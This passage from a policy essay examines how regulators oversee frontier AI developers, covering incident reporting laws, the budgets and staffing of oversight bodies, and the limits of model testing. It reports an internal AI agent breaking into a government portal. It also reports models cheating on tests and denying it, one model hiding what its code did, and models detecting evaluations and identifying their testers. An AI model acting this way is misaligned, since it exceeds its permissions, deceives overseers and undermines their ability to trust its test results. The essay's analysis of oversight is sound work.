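The bigger weakness is that regulators mostly receive summaries. A summary leaves out the underlying data, like the valve record that gives the inspector a closing time without the pressure trace. If the developer has misunderstood a result, the regulator cannot correct the mistake from a summary. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required an independent audit every year from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticises the bill's lack of verification.

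The public will see less than the regulators. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). From 2027, California will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information. Confidentiality can make companies more candid, as it did in the nuclear industry's peer reviews, but it also stops outside experts from noticing what the regulator has missed.

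### What remains voluntary

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can't compel companies to share models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days. An overseer that depends on goodwill can therefore lose access even if its relations with the companies are good.

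US federal testing is voluntary too. An article summarised in Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit powerful models for government cybersecurity tests before release. Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI testing effort in 2023, thinks its evaluators should have worked inside and alongside the developers, but they had too little access. He wrote in August 2026 that this was still the case.

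Voluntary disclosure can still be valuable. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. But a company that discloses voluntarily can choose what to include and how long to wait.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

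Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
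| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

OpenAI had sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI apologised. It said it had wanted to investigate and give a full account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

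OpenAI recorded the breach about two thirds of the way through the 83 days before the email, so for most of that period both the developer and the government may have been unaware of it. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government therefore learned of the breach of its portal partly because a company elsewhere had caught OpenAI's agents doing something similar.

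The remaining 29 days are a clear case of missing facts. A duty to report within 72 hours, like New York's, could have reduced them to three. But the breach would probably not have triggered that duty, or California's. Most incidents covered by California's law involve death, injury or a disaster that could hurt more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of such a disaster. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

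A California emergency services official told a hearing in August that even the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That month OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach but had not told Australia.

A report to California might not have reached Australia anyway. SB 53 allows the state to pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government, but doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. The EU's code is broader. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches even by unreleased models, so it might apply to a similar attack on a European government.

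OpenAI also decided which incidents were serious enough to disclose. Before the agent broke into the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI said this incident did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Failed attempts are like near misses on an oil rig, and an overseer that never hears of them has much less chance to act before an attempt succeeds.

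### Finding a model and testing it

A reactor has a known address, and the NRC's resident inspectors can watch it operate. Kwon and Casper contrast this with AI, where overseers have no comparable view of internal systems. A data centre also has an address, but an inspector walking through it could not tell from the machines which models were running or what those models were doing.

An overseer with access to a model, though, can test it much more cheaply than a reactor or an oil well. Suppose an agent attempts a break-in once in 1,000 tasks. An overseer that gives it 3,000 tasks has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt. At 50 cents a task, the test would cost $1,500. Overseers can't repeatedly expose a reactor to real tsunamis in this way. Several overseers can also test copies of the same model at once, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

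This advantage shrinks when the behaviour is very rare. If the agent attempts a break-in once in a million tasks, the same test needs about three million tasks and costs $1.5 million. A developer that runs billions of tasks would see such behaviour thousands of times. The overseer would then learn more from the developer's records than from its own tests.

The overseer also needs the right version of the model, with the tools that the developer's staff give it. Tests of OpenAI's public models might have revealed little about an internal agent that lacked those models' safeguards. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

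### How much of the gap law could close

A stronger law could make developers disclose most of the missing facts, because they already have them. It could require them to list the models they use internally, hand over the underlying test results and let inspectors examine records of how the models behaved. It could also require prompt reports of break-ins and serious failed attempts to the regulator and the organisation affected.

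Legislators would still have to choose which internal models to cover. Kwon and Casper suggest basing this on what a model does, such as whether it can access sensitive systems, or on whether the computing power used to run it exceeds a threshold. What a model does is a better guide to danger, but judging it relies on the developer's description. A computing threshold is easier to verify but could miss a dangerous model that uses little computing power.

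Developers reasonably worry about trade secrets, but banks, drug companies and nuclear plants already give regulators confidential information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that US states exchange AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help a state that receives few reports itself, but it would not make the reports more detailed.

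Penalties would have to be higher to deter developers. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, amendments cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even if a developer were certain to be caught, $1 million would be very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though bad publicity may deter it more. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act in November, which should at least improve the chance of detection.

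Employees can also give overseers information that the company has not selected. SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and amendments to the bill removed contractors from its coverage. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper. Extending whistleblower protection to everyone who works on a model would add little burden, and an engineer who only uses an internal agent may be the first to see it misbehave.

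*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more hopeful about SB 53 than Kwon and Casper are. It describes the law as a first step that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify what the companies tell them. This makes sense because the companies have much of the expertise. But so far the law provides much more for trust than for verification, and even *Trust but Verify* calls on California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

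Developers can't disclose what they haven't noticed. A law could require them to monitor their internal agents and keep the records, which would have helped in the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. To check that claim, an overseer would need access to the monitoring system and people who could find one break-in among billions of runs.

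## Staff, pay and computing power at AI oversight bodies

Searching billions of runs for one break-in takes specialists and a lot of computing power. Overseers of frontier AI have very different amounts of both. Britain's AISI, the best-staffed public testing body, has no legal power over developers.

| Overseer | What it is | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Research institute in the UK's science department | None; tests models by agreement |
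| CAISSI | Testing centre in the US Commerce Department | None; tests models by agreement |
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission | The Commission can demand documents and access to models, and can fine developers |
| California | Emergency services office collects reports; attorney general enforces | Penalties of up to $1 million |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Registration and reports from January 2027 |
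| METR | US nonprofit that tests models and investigates incidents | None |
| Apollo Research | London firm that tests models, especially for deception | None |

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The EU's AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so its AI Office doesn't need every skill in-house. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but this included lawyers and policy specialists.

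California's emergency services office mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Both are used to handling urgent or confidential reports, but their older work didn't require staff who could interpret an AI model's behaviour.

AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office all belong to organisations that also promote the technology. AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists growth first among its aims and has been setting up "AI Growth Zones" to attract investment, according to DSIT (2026). Reformers ended this kind of arrangement in offshore oil and Japanese nuclear power. It matters less for AISI, which doesn't license anything, than it would for a body that could block a model.

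### Budgets and staff at AISI and CAISSI

By July 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26, to "maintain current operations". Because the yearly amount is fixed, it will pay for less each year if salaries rise.

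The government changed its mind after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. HM Treasury promised AISI another £120 million on top of the £240 million planned for the four years (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It did not say how long the extra money had to last.

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of AISI's budget. That is right for AISI's budget before the increase, which was £60 million, or $80.5 million at the rate of about $1.34 to the pound that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October. If Britain spreads the extra £120 million over four years, AISI's annual budget will be about 12 times CAISSI's.

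Ten million dollars would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, with nothing left for computing. CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was running both.

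CAISSI also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money. The lack of published reports makes it harder to tell who is right.

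A small centre has to get some of its tests from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the data company Scale worked with CAISSI to publish DualChem, a set of chemistry tests meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models. Scale has long experience of building such tests, but it also sells training data to developers, and in 2025 Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in it. CAISSI is in much the same position as the offshore regulators that adopted the oil industry's standards, and it needs its own chemists to identify what DualChem leaves out.

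### How AISI hired people for less than industry pays

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*. The top salary consists of £74,605 in base pay and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which almost doubles it. AISI's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of base pay, excluding the allowance, or about £21,600 a year at the top salary.

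These salaries are high for the civil service but low for the AI industry. When the institute opened in 2023, its first advertisements offered £85,000 to £135,000, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack. The same article cites a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million.

AISI made up for some of the difference by hiring quickly. Leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, which ordinary civil service recruitment can't match because it requires open competition for each post. In 2024 AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution. The law allows exceptions to open competition when the civil service needs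 them. The commission gave AISI "class approvals", which let it hire a small number of people for specified kinds of role as long as it put them through technical and behavioural interviews. Once AISI had shown it was meeting the conditions, the commission let AISI's department make more appointments by exception. The commission publishes all such appointments above a certain level of pay.

AISI also offers staff benefits other than pay that are hard to get elsewhere. It advertises access to several frontier models before their release, "ample compute", freedom from commercial pressure and opportunities to publish. Researchers at a developer can normally study only that company's unreleased models, so AISI can offer a broader view of the field than its competitors for staff.

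Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has been very effective at bringing top technical people into government. Its growth to more than 100 technical staff supports this but doesn't show how long they stay. In 2026 AISI was looking for someone to work on pay and retention, which its *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* calls "top priorities" for the institute's director and chief technical officer. The person hired would help develop "non-standard reward approaches", so AISI evidently doesn't think it has solved the problem.

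The hiring exceptions could add to turnover. The Civil Service Commission describes them as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period". Staff on fixed-term contracts have to think about their next employer, which may well be a company whose models they are testing.

### One pool of specialists

Developers and overseers recruit from the same small group of people. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has hired senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, an extreme example, worked on safety at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR later grew, and led AI safety at CAISSI's predecessor. In 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

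Oversight bodies have good reason to hire people from AI developers. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which tests the developer finds hard to interpret and what staff tend to skip before a deadline. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), AI companies and safety officials said that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers were well suited to evaluating models.

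The argument against hiring the operators' former employees is that they may still feel loyal to the operators or hope to return, though the evidence on lawyers and patent examiners is mixed. Separately, overseers who share the operators' outlook can overlook the same things, even if they are honest.

The dispute became public in September 2026, when the White House and the industry were discussing who should check AI systems. Some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics also objected to evaluators' ties, including those of people at METR, to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members think AI could threaten human survival.

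The argument was partly about the investigation that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, carried out into the Hugging Face attack. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano. METR said that Christiano joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR.

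Closeness to developers might make an evaluator lenient, while sympathy with effective altruism might lead it to exaggerate its warnings. Leniency is more worrying, because a developer has the data and the motive to rebut a warning it thinks is exaggerated, while a danger that the evaluator plays down may stay hidden. Curi's article gives no example of a finding that METR got wrong, but the critics' complaint about the marriage and the job move is reasonable. Evaluators could answer much of it by publishing such ties alongside their reports and keeping the people concerned away from the relevant cases.

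A shared outlook is harder to disclose, since the people who hold it may not notice it. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary. He may be right, though his firm sells evaluations, which gives him an interest in criticizing other people's. Outsiders were similarly right to ask why aviation engineers thought so much about preventing crashes and so little about surviving them. An overseer could guard against a shared outlook by hiring some people from other fields, such as accident investigators or hospital statisticians, and teaching them about AI.

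A White House official drew a different conclusion, telling Curi that companies have the most expertise on AI and need to agree among themselves on what they want. This is close to the strong form of the objection from expertise. But developers would also be drawing on the same small pool of experts, and they have a much stronger interest in the result.

### Why computing power is a form of expertise

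AI models process text in small units called tokens, and developers charge outside users by the token. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only those with tokens and advanced chips can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. He was speaking on a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

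AI researchers need computing power to develop their skills as well as to run tests. Nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design alone, so researchers learn mostly by running it. A model that fails a task may succeed with better tools, clearer instructions or more time. A tester who has tried many combinations learns to recognise whether a failure reflects the model or a badly designed test. The Moscow physicists learned to measure their sapphire crystals in much the same way, through days of small adjustments.

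Suppose a test of an AI agent has 200 tasks, the tester runs each task ten times, and each run costs $20. Testing the agent with one combination of tools and instructions costs $40,000, and testing it with six costs $240,000. A team that can afford only one combination gets a sixth of the practice and may report that a model can't do something when it can. Developers get this practice constantly while building their products.

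Finding out why a model behaves badly can be very expensive. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the data or reward that might be responsible and see whether the behaviour disappears. An overseer can do this with small models, but no overseer has the budget to repeat a frontier training run. To explain a frontier model's behaviour, overseers have to rely on smaller experiments or on those the developer runs.

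Overseers that can't afford enough computing power may have to accept it from the companies they check. According to Frazier, METR and Redwood worked unpaid on the Hugging Face investigation, without access to all the relevant files, and used $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, which would pay for 20,000 runs at $20 each. METR can still truthfully say that it takes no money from developers, since credits for testing OpenAI's models don't pay salaries. But the amount of credit OpenAI provided limited how much the investigators could test.

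The British government is accepting similar help on a much larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered its new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits, more than the extra money for AISI. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and will not check the two companies, so the offer creates no direct conflict of interest for AISI. But in a dispute with either company, the government would risk losing that company's credits.

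Public computers remove only part of this dependence. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, in July 2025. Researchers can run a model on such a machine without the developer's permission if its weights are public, but the developers of the strongest models keep the weights private. Free software helps too. Several other national institutes use AISI's testing platform, Inspect, so they don't have to write their own.

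### Staff and pay compared with nuclear power and aviation

AISI has few people by the standards of older regulators, although the difference depends heavily on what one counts:

| Overseer | Staff | Companies overseen | Staff per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2010 | About 4,000 | 26 | 154 |
| FAA office for Boeing, 2019 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| AISI, 2026 | About 100 technical staff | 5 | 20 |

The last row assumes five companies, roughly the number of leading US developers. Including Chinese developers would lower the ratio. The NRC's total includes administrators and people who regulate radioactive material in hospitals, while AISI's counts only technical staff. The FAA's figure covers a single office, where only 24 of the 45 staff were engineers. That is close to AISI's 20 technical staff per developer, and the reviewers of the 737 MAX thought the FAA office had too few engineers.

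AISI's staff also do research, so fewer than 20 people per developer are testing models at any one time. If AISI tests about 12 models a year, roughly its average since opening, each could get at most a month's work from the entire technical team. That is a lot of attention for one model, but it would be much less useful if three developers released models in the same week.

AISI is better funded than its headcount suggests. Its planned budget is about $16 million for each of the five developers. INPO, the US nuclear industry's own inspection body, spent $99 million on 26 companies in 2010, or about $3.8 million each. CAISI has $2 million for each developer and has to buy computing power out of that.

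AI differs most from the older industries in pay. The median US nuclear engineer earned about $127,500 in May 2024, and the median aerospace engineer about $135,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The federal grades that many experienced Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineers hold paid roughly $118,000 to $181,000 in the Washington area that year. A nuclear regulator can therefore offer about what a typical engineer would earn in industry.

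OpenAI reportedly paid some AI researchers $1 million, roughly five times AISI's highest advertised salary of about $195,000. The comparison is crude because the $1 million figure is from 2018, applies to star researchers and probably understates what they earn now, while the nuclear and aerospace figures are for typical engineers. Most people AISI hires could not earn $1 million elsewhere, so the ratio for them is much lower. But the 25 per cent supplement that helped offshore regulators would do little to attract the best-paid AI researchers.

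### What more money could buy

CAISI's shortage is largely a budget choice. Britain, a much smaller country with far fewer AI companies, spends eight times as much. A fee of 1 per cent of revenue on just two developers, each with revenue of $500 million a year, would raise another $10 million and double CAISI's budget. That revenue is the threshold for the heaviest duties in California and New York. A shortage of computing power for tests is also largely a budget choice, because an overseer can buy most of what it needs.

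A government could afford to pay a small number of researchers star salaries. Twenty researchers at $1 million each would cost about £15 million a year, a quarter of AISI's planned budget. The obstacle is that ministers would have to defend paying officials several times as much as the prime minister. A government that won't do this can still hire very good people, as AISI has, but it will probably lose some of them.

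Money does less to increase the number of qualified people. If AISI, the AI Office and New York all raise their pay at once, they will partly be bidding against one another until universities and developers train more people. Knowledge of frontier models also goes out of date quickly. The inspectors whom INPO borrows from nuclear companies return to plants that have barely changed, but an AI researcher who left a developer two years ago has missed several generations of models. An overseer therefore needs continuing contact with current work as well as good recruits.

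The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets some of this contact by testing models before release. It also wants to develop best practice with the companies, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stresses that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for them. That makes cooperation easier but leaves it voluntary. The US team that Taylor helped set up lacked both funding and access to work inside the developers. Congress could provide the funding in a single budget, but access would require the companies' consent or a law.

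## Whether anyone outside the developers can judge the evidence

An AI overseer with plenty of money, good staff and legal access to every frontier model would still have to work out what its test results meant. Developers have an advantage because they test their models constantly and see how people use them. But developers also fail to understand much of what their models do, and outsiders can practise on AI in ways that nuclear and aviation regulators never could with reactors and airliners.

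### Drawing out a model's full ability

In model testing, elicitation means finding the tools, instructions and time limit that let a model perform best. A method that works for one company's models may not work for another's. By the time an overseer first sees a new model, the developer's staff have usually worked with several earlier versions of it.

Standard tests of AI agents limit how much computing power an agent can use on a task. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that raising the limit changes how capable agents appear, how hard a task they can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Two overseers with different computing budgets could therefore test the same models and disagree about how soon models will develop a dangerous ability.

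Scores can also be too high. All five models that AISI tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Somebody has to read what a model did to find out whether it got its score without cheating.

Reading this evidence takes skill. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that tempt a model to cheat, and found almost no cheating on most of them. The automatic grader had marked some answers as cheating, but they looked so honest that the researcher suspected a bug in the grader. On closer inspection, the model had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, which concealed what the code did.

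The inspector with the pressure trace also had evidence in the file that was easy to miss. In this case, though, an outsider noticed the evidence after a couple of days' work. The outsider's skill came from testing many models, which doesn't require working for a developer.

### Few settled methods

A regulator with modest skill can still enforce a good standard written by someone else, but AI overseers have few such standards to adopt. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of public AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on best practice in July. The guidance, NAAIMES (2026), mainly covers automated tests of what a model can do, such as multiple-choice questions, and does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests.

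Developers don't have a settled method either. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is presented as a snapshot of current practice because the science is advancing so rapidly. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as still relatively immature.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. It said that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. AISI was the best-staffed public body in the field and had tested models for three years, but it was still working out what good practice should be. It wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

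The lack of standards makes an overseer's work harder, because its staff have to use their own judgement more often. But it also reduces the developers' head start. An aviation designee usually had 15 to 20 years' experience, which a new FAA engineer could not match. Nobody has tested frontier AI agents for that long. A good recruit can catch up fairly quickly, although what they learn will go out of date quickly.

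### What a test cannot rule out

A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because a more skilful tester might have got the model to show it. The same problem affects tests of how a model tends to behave. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with some of the work, and those refusals reveal little about what the models would do if they took part.

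Engineers in older industries can't prove that a design has no faults either, but they can use physics to predict what will happen in conditions between those they have tested. If a steel beam has held 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold 15. AI researchers have no comparable theory. An agent that has respected 1,000 warnings may ignore the next one because the wording is different.

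AI differs from most older technologies in this respect. The difference makes a clean test result less reassuring for everyone, including the developer, who also has to rely on tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a reactor, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* defines evaluation awareness as frontier AI systems' ability to detect when they are being tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use test results to help decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and what safeguards it needs. If a model hides an ability or behaves unusually well during a test, a company may release it with too few safeguards.

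Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models have recognised when their behaviour was being tested and that this has affected the results. One of them works at Apollo Research and the other at OpenAI, so an outside evaluator and a developer agree on this.

Models can also work out who is testing them. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed test environment. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Overseers of AI may therefore have to disguise their tests, which nuclear inspectors never have to do.

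It is harder to predict what a model will do once it recognises a test. On one task, peralice added a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark that measures how agents behave. Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 per cent of attempts, down from 34 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The researcher called these results very tentative.

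A larger study by OpenAI got a different result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests with their decisions in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure did. Giving it the correct purpose shifted its performance in the opposite direction from giving it a false one.

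The two studies are compatible, because the line that peralice added mentioned behaviour and so gave the model a hint about the test's purpose as well as revealing that there was a test. Together, the studies suggest that a tester needs to know what a model thinks the test is for. A good or bad result may reflect whether the model guessed that purpose correctly.

The most direct way to detect such distortions is to compare tests with real use. In 2014 outside researchers measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesel cars on the road and found far more pollution than the cars had produced in the laboratory. Volkswagen later admitted that its software recognised laboratory tests. The researchers could rent a car and drive it, but only developers have broad records of how people use their AI models. Hsu and Arnesen could make their comparison because they work for OpenAI, which says it is starting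 to track the difference between tests and real use. An overseer would need the same records to make the comparison itself, so part of what looks like a lack of skill is a lack of information, which a law could require developers to share.

### Rost's case that AI is different in kind

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight requires an overseer able to assess what it oversees. An overseer that only lacks facts could understand the system if someone disclosed them. Rost thinks disclosure fails once a system becomes much more capable than the people checking it, because they may not be able to understand what is disclosed. He thinks interactional expertise also starts to become inadequate at that point, and he expects the gap in capability to widen as models improve and people stay much the same.

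He contrasts AI oversight with nuclear inspection. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can count the centrifuges that enrich uranium and measure traces of radioactive material without needing to be as capable as the people who built the plant. Overseers can't count an AI model's abilities in this way.

Rost rated six arrangements against six requirements that he drew from political theory. He asked, for example, whether outsiders can correct or stop a system and whether the people it affects can challenge decisions. He ordered the cases by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers, starting with the smallest gap. The list includes the IAEA only because people have proposed it as a model for AI, so he left it out of the comparison.

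| Arrangement | What obscures the overseer's view | Would disclosure be enough? | Requirements strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that advise US judges on sentencing | Trade secrets | Yes | 3 |
| US approval of AI medical devices | More than 1,250 devices to keep track of | Partly | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn broad principles into technical rules | Partly | 3 |
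| IAEA inspections as a model for AI | AI abilities can't be counted like centrifuges | No | Left out |
| AISI | Models may detect tests and adapt to them | No | 4 |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Developers set, run and interpret their own tests | No | 6 |

On this account, disclosure stops working when a system adapts to oversight or when the overseen company controls the whole process, and the system's raw ability matters less. Rost predicts that a powerful climate model would remain easy to oversee through disclosure, while a weaker system that responds strategically to its overseers would not.

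Rost admits that six cases can't separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of weak institutions. Ordering the cases by the age of the institution would fit his ratings about as well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, has regulated since 1906 and can order recalls, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023 and no outside body enforces them. Without the voluntary commitments, the scores are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which show little trend. Rost designed the scheme and did all the rating himself, and he presents the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

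His ratings of AISI weaken the argument further. He marks it down on four requirements because no law created it, ministers changed its remit, developers can withdraw their cooperation, and AISI can't make them change or withhold a model. A statute could fix most of this. None of the four ratings depends on models outsmarting their testers, although he considers AISI the clearest evidence for his view.

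The more basic difficulty is that Rost describes a gap between people and models, while the objection from expertise concerns a gap between outsiders and developers. If a model becomes too capable for people to assess, OpenAI's staff will have the same trouble as AISI's. That would be an argument for developing such models more slowly, or not at all, but not for letting developers oversee themselves. Rost doesn't argue for that either, and he gives self-regulation the worst score in his sample.

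He also says that people can normally decide which experts to trust by their record, their conflicts of interest and how they fare against rivals. A frontier model has no comparable community of peers. But an overseer has to decide which human testers to trust, and those testers do have rivals who criticise their work. For instance, the title of the post about Fable 5.2 originally called the model paranoid, and peralice changed it after another researcher commented on the post.

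Rost's strongest point is that some forms of control require less understanding than others. A regulator can order a company to shut down a system without knowing how it works inside. The regulator still needs to know when to give that order, but it might reasonably give it because the developer cannot explain a worrying result.

### What developers don't know either

Boeing's engineers wrote the rules that the 737 MAX's MCAS software followed, so they could have told the FAA exactly when it would push the nose down. Developers of frontier models don't write a model's behaviour this way. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, then run tests to find out how it behaves. They therefore learn less about a model's behaviour from building it than engineers learn about an aircraft's from building one.

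Public bodies and developers both acknowledge this ignorance. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers can't yet guarantee that their AI agents will always behave as intended, and that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in several respects. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

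OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company checks whether its own models behave as intended. OpenAI runs fixed sets of tests, monitors its models during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. The paper explains where each method falls short and discusses whether results are less valid when a model recognises that it is being tested.

A developer's claim to know more than outsiders is weak when nobody understands the danger. NASA's engineers were wrongly confident about boosters they did not fully understand. An overseer of AI can at least insist that a developer not treat a result as understood until someone can explain it.

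Developers still have a better chance than overseers of learning what they don't yet know. They have more computing power, the records of how they trained each model and the means to retrain it. An overseer that wants to learn as quickly needs to see the developers' experiments, and preferably to suggest some.

Outsiders are beginning to get this kind of contact. In November 2026 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out an agreement for some of the research group's staff to work at OpenAI for six weeks. They will examine how well the company's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and report to both OpenAI and the public. The Glasgow physicists learned a great deal from one week in Moscow, so six weeks could be enough to pick up habits that OpenAI's staff would not think to write down. But the pilot needed OpenAI's agreement, and a short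 visit won't keep assessors up to date with methods that change every few months.

### How outsiders can practise

It is easier to start learning to test AI than to inspect nuclear reactors, because all you need is a computer. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a playbook describing the software it had spent two years building, with links to much of the code. AISI intended it for anyone from a researcher running a first test to an organisation starting from nothing. It has also released a tool that helps people follow an agent's work through long records, and another that stops a test once the result is clear.

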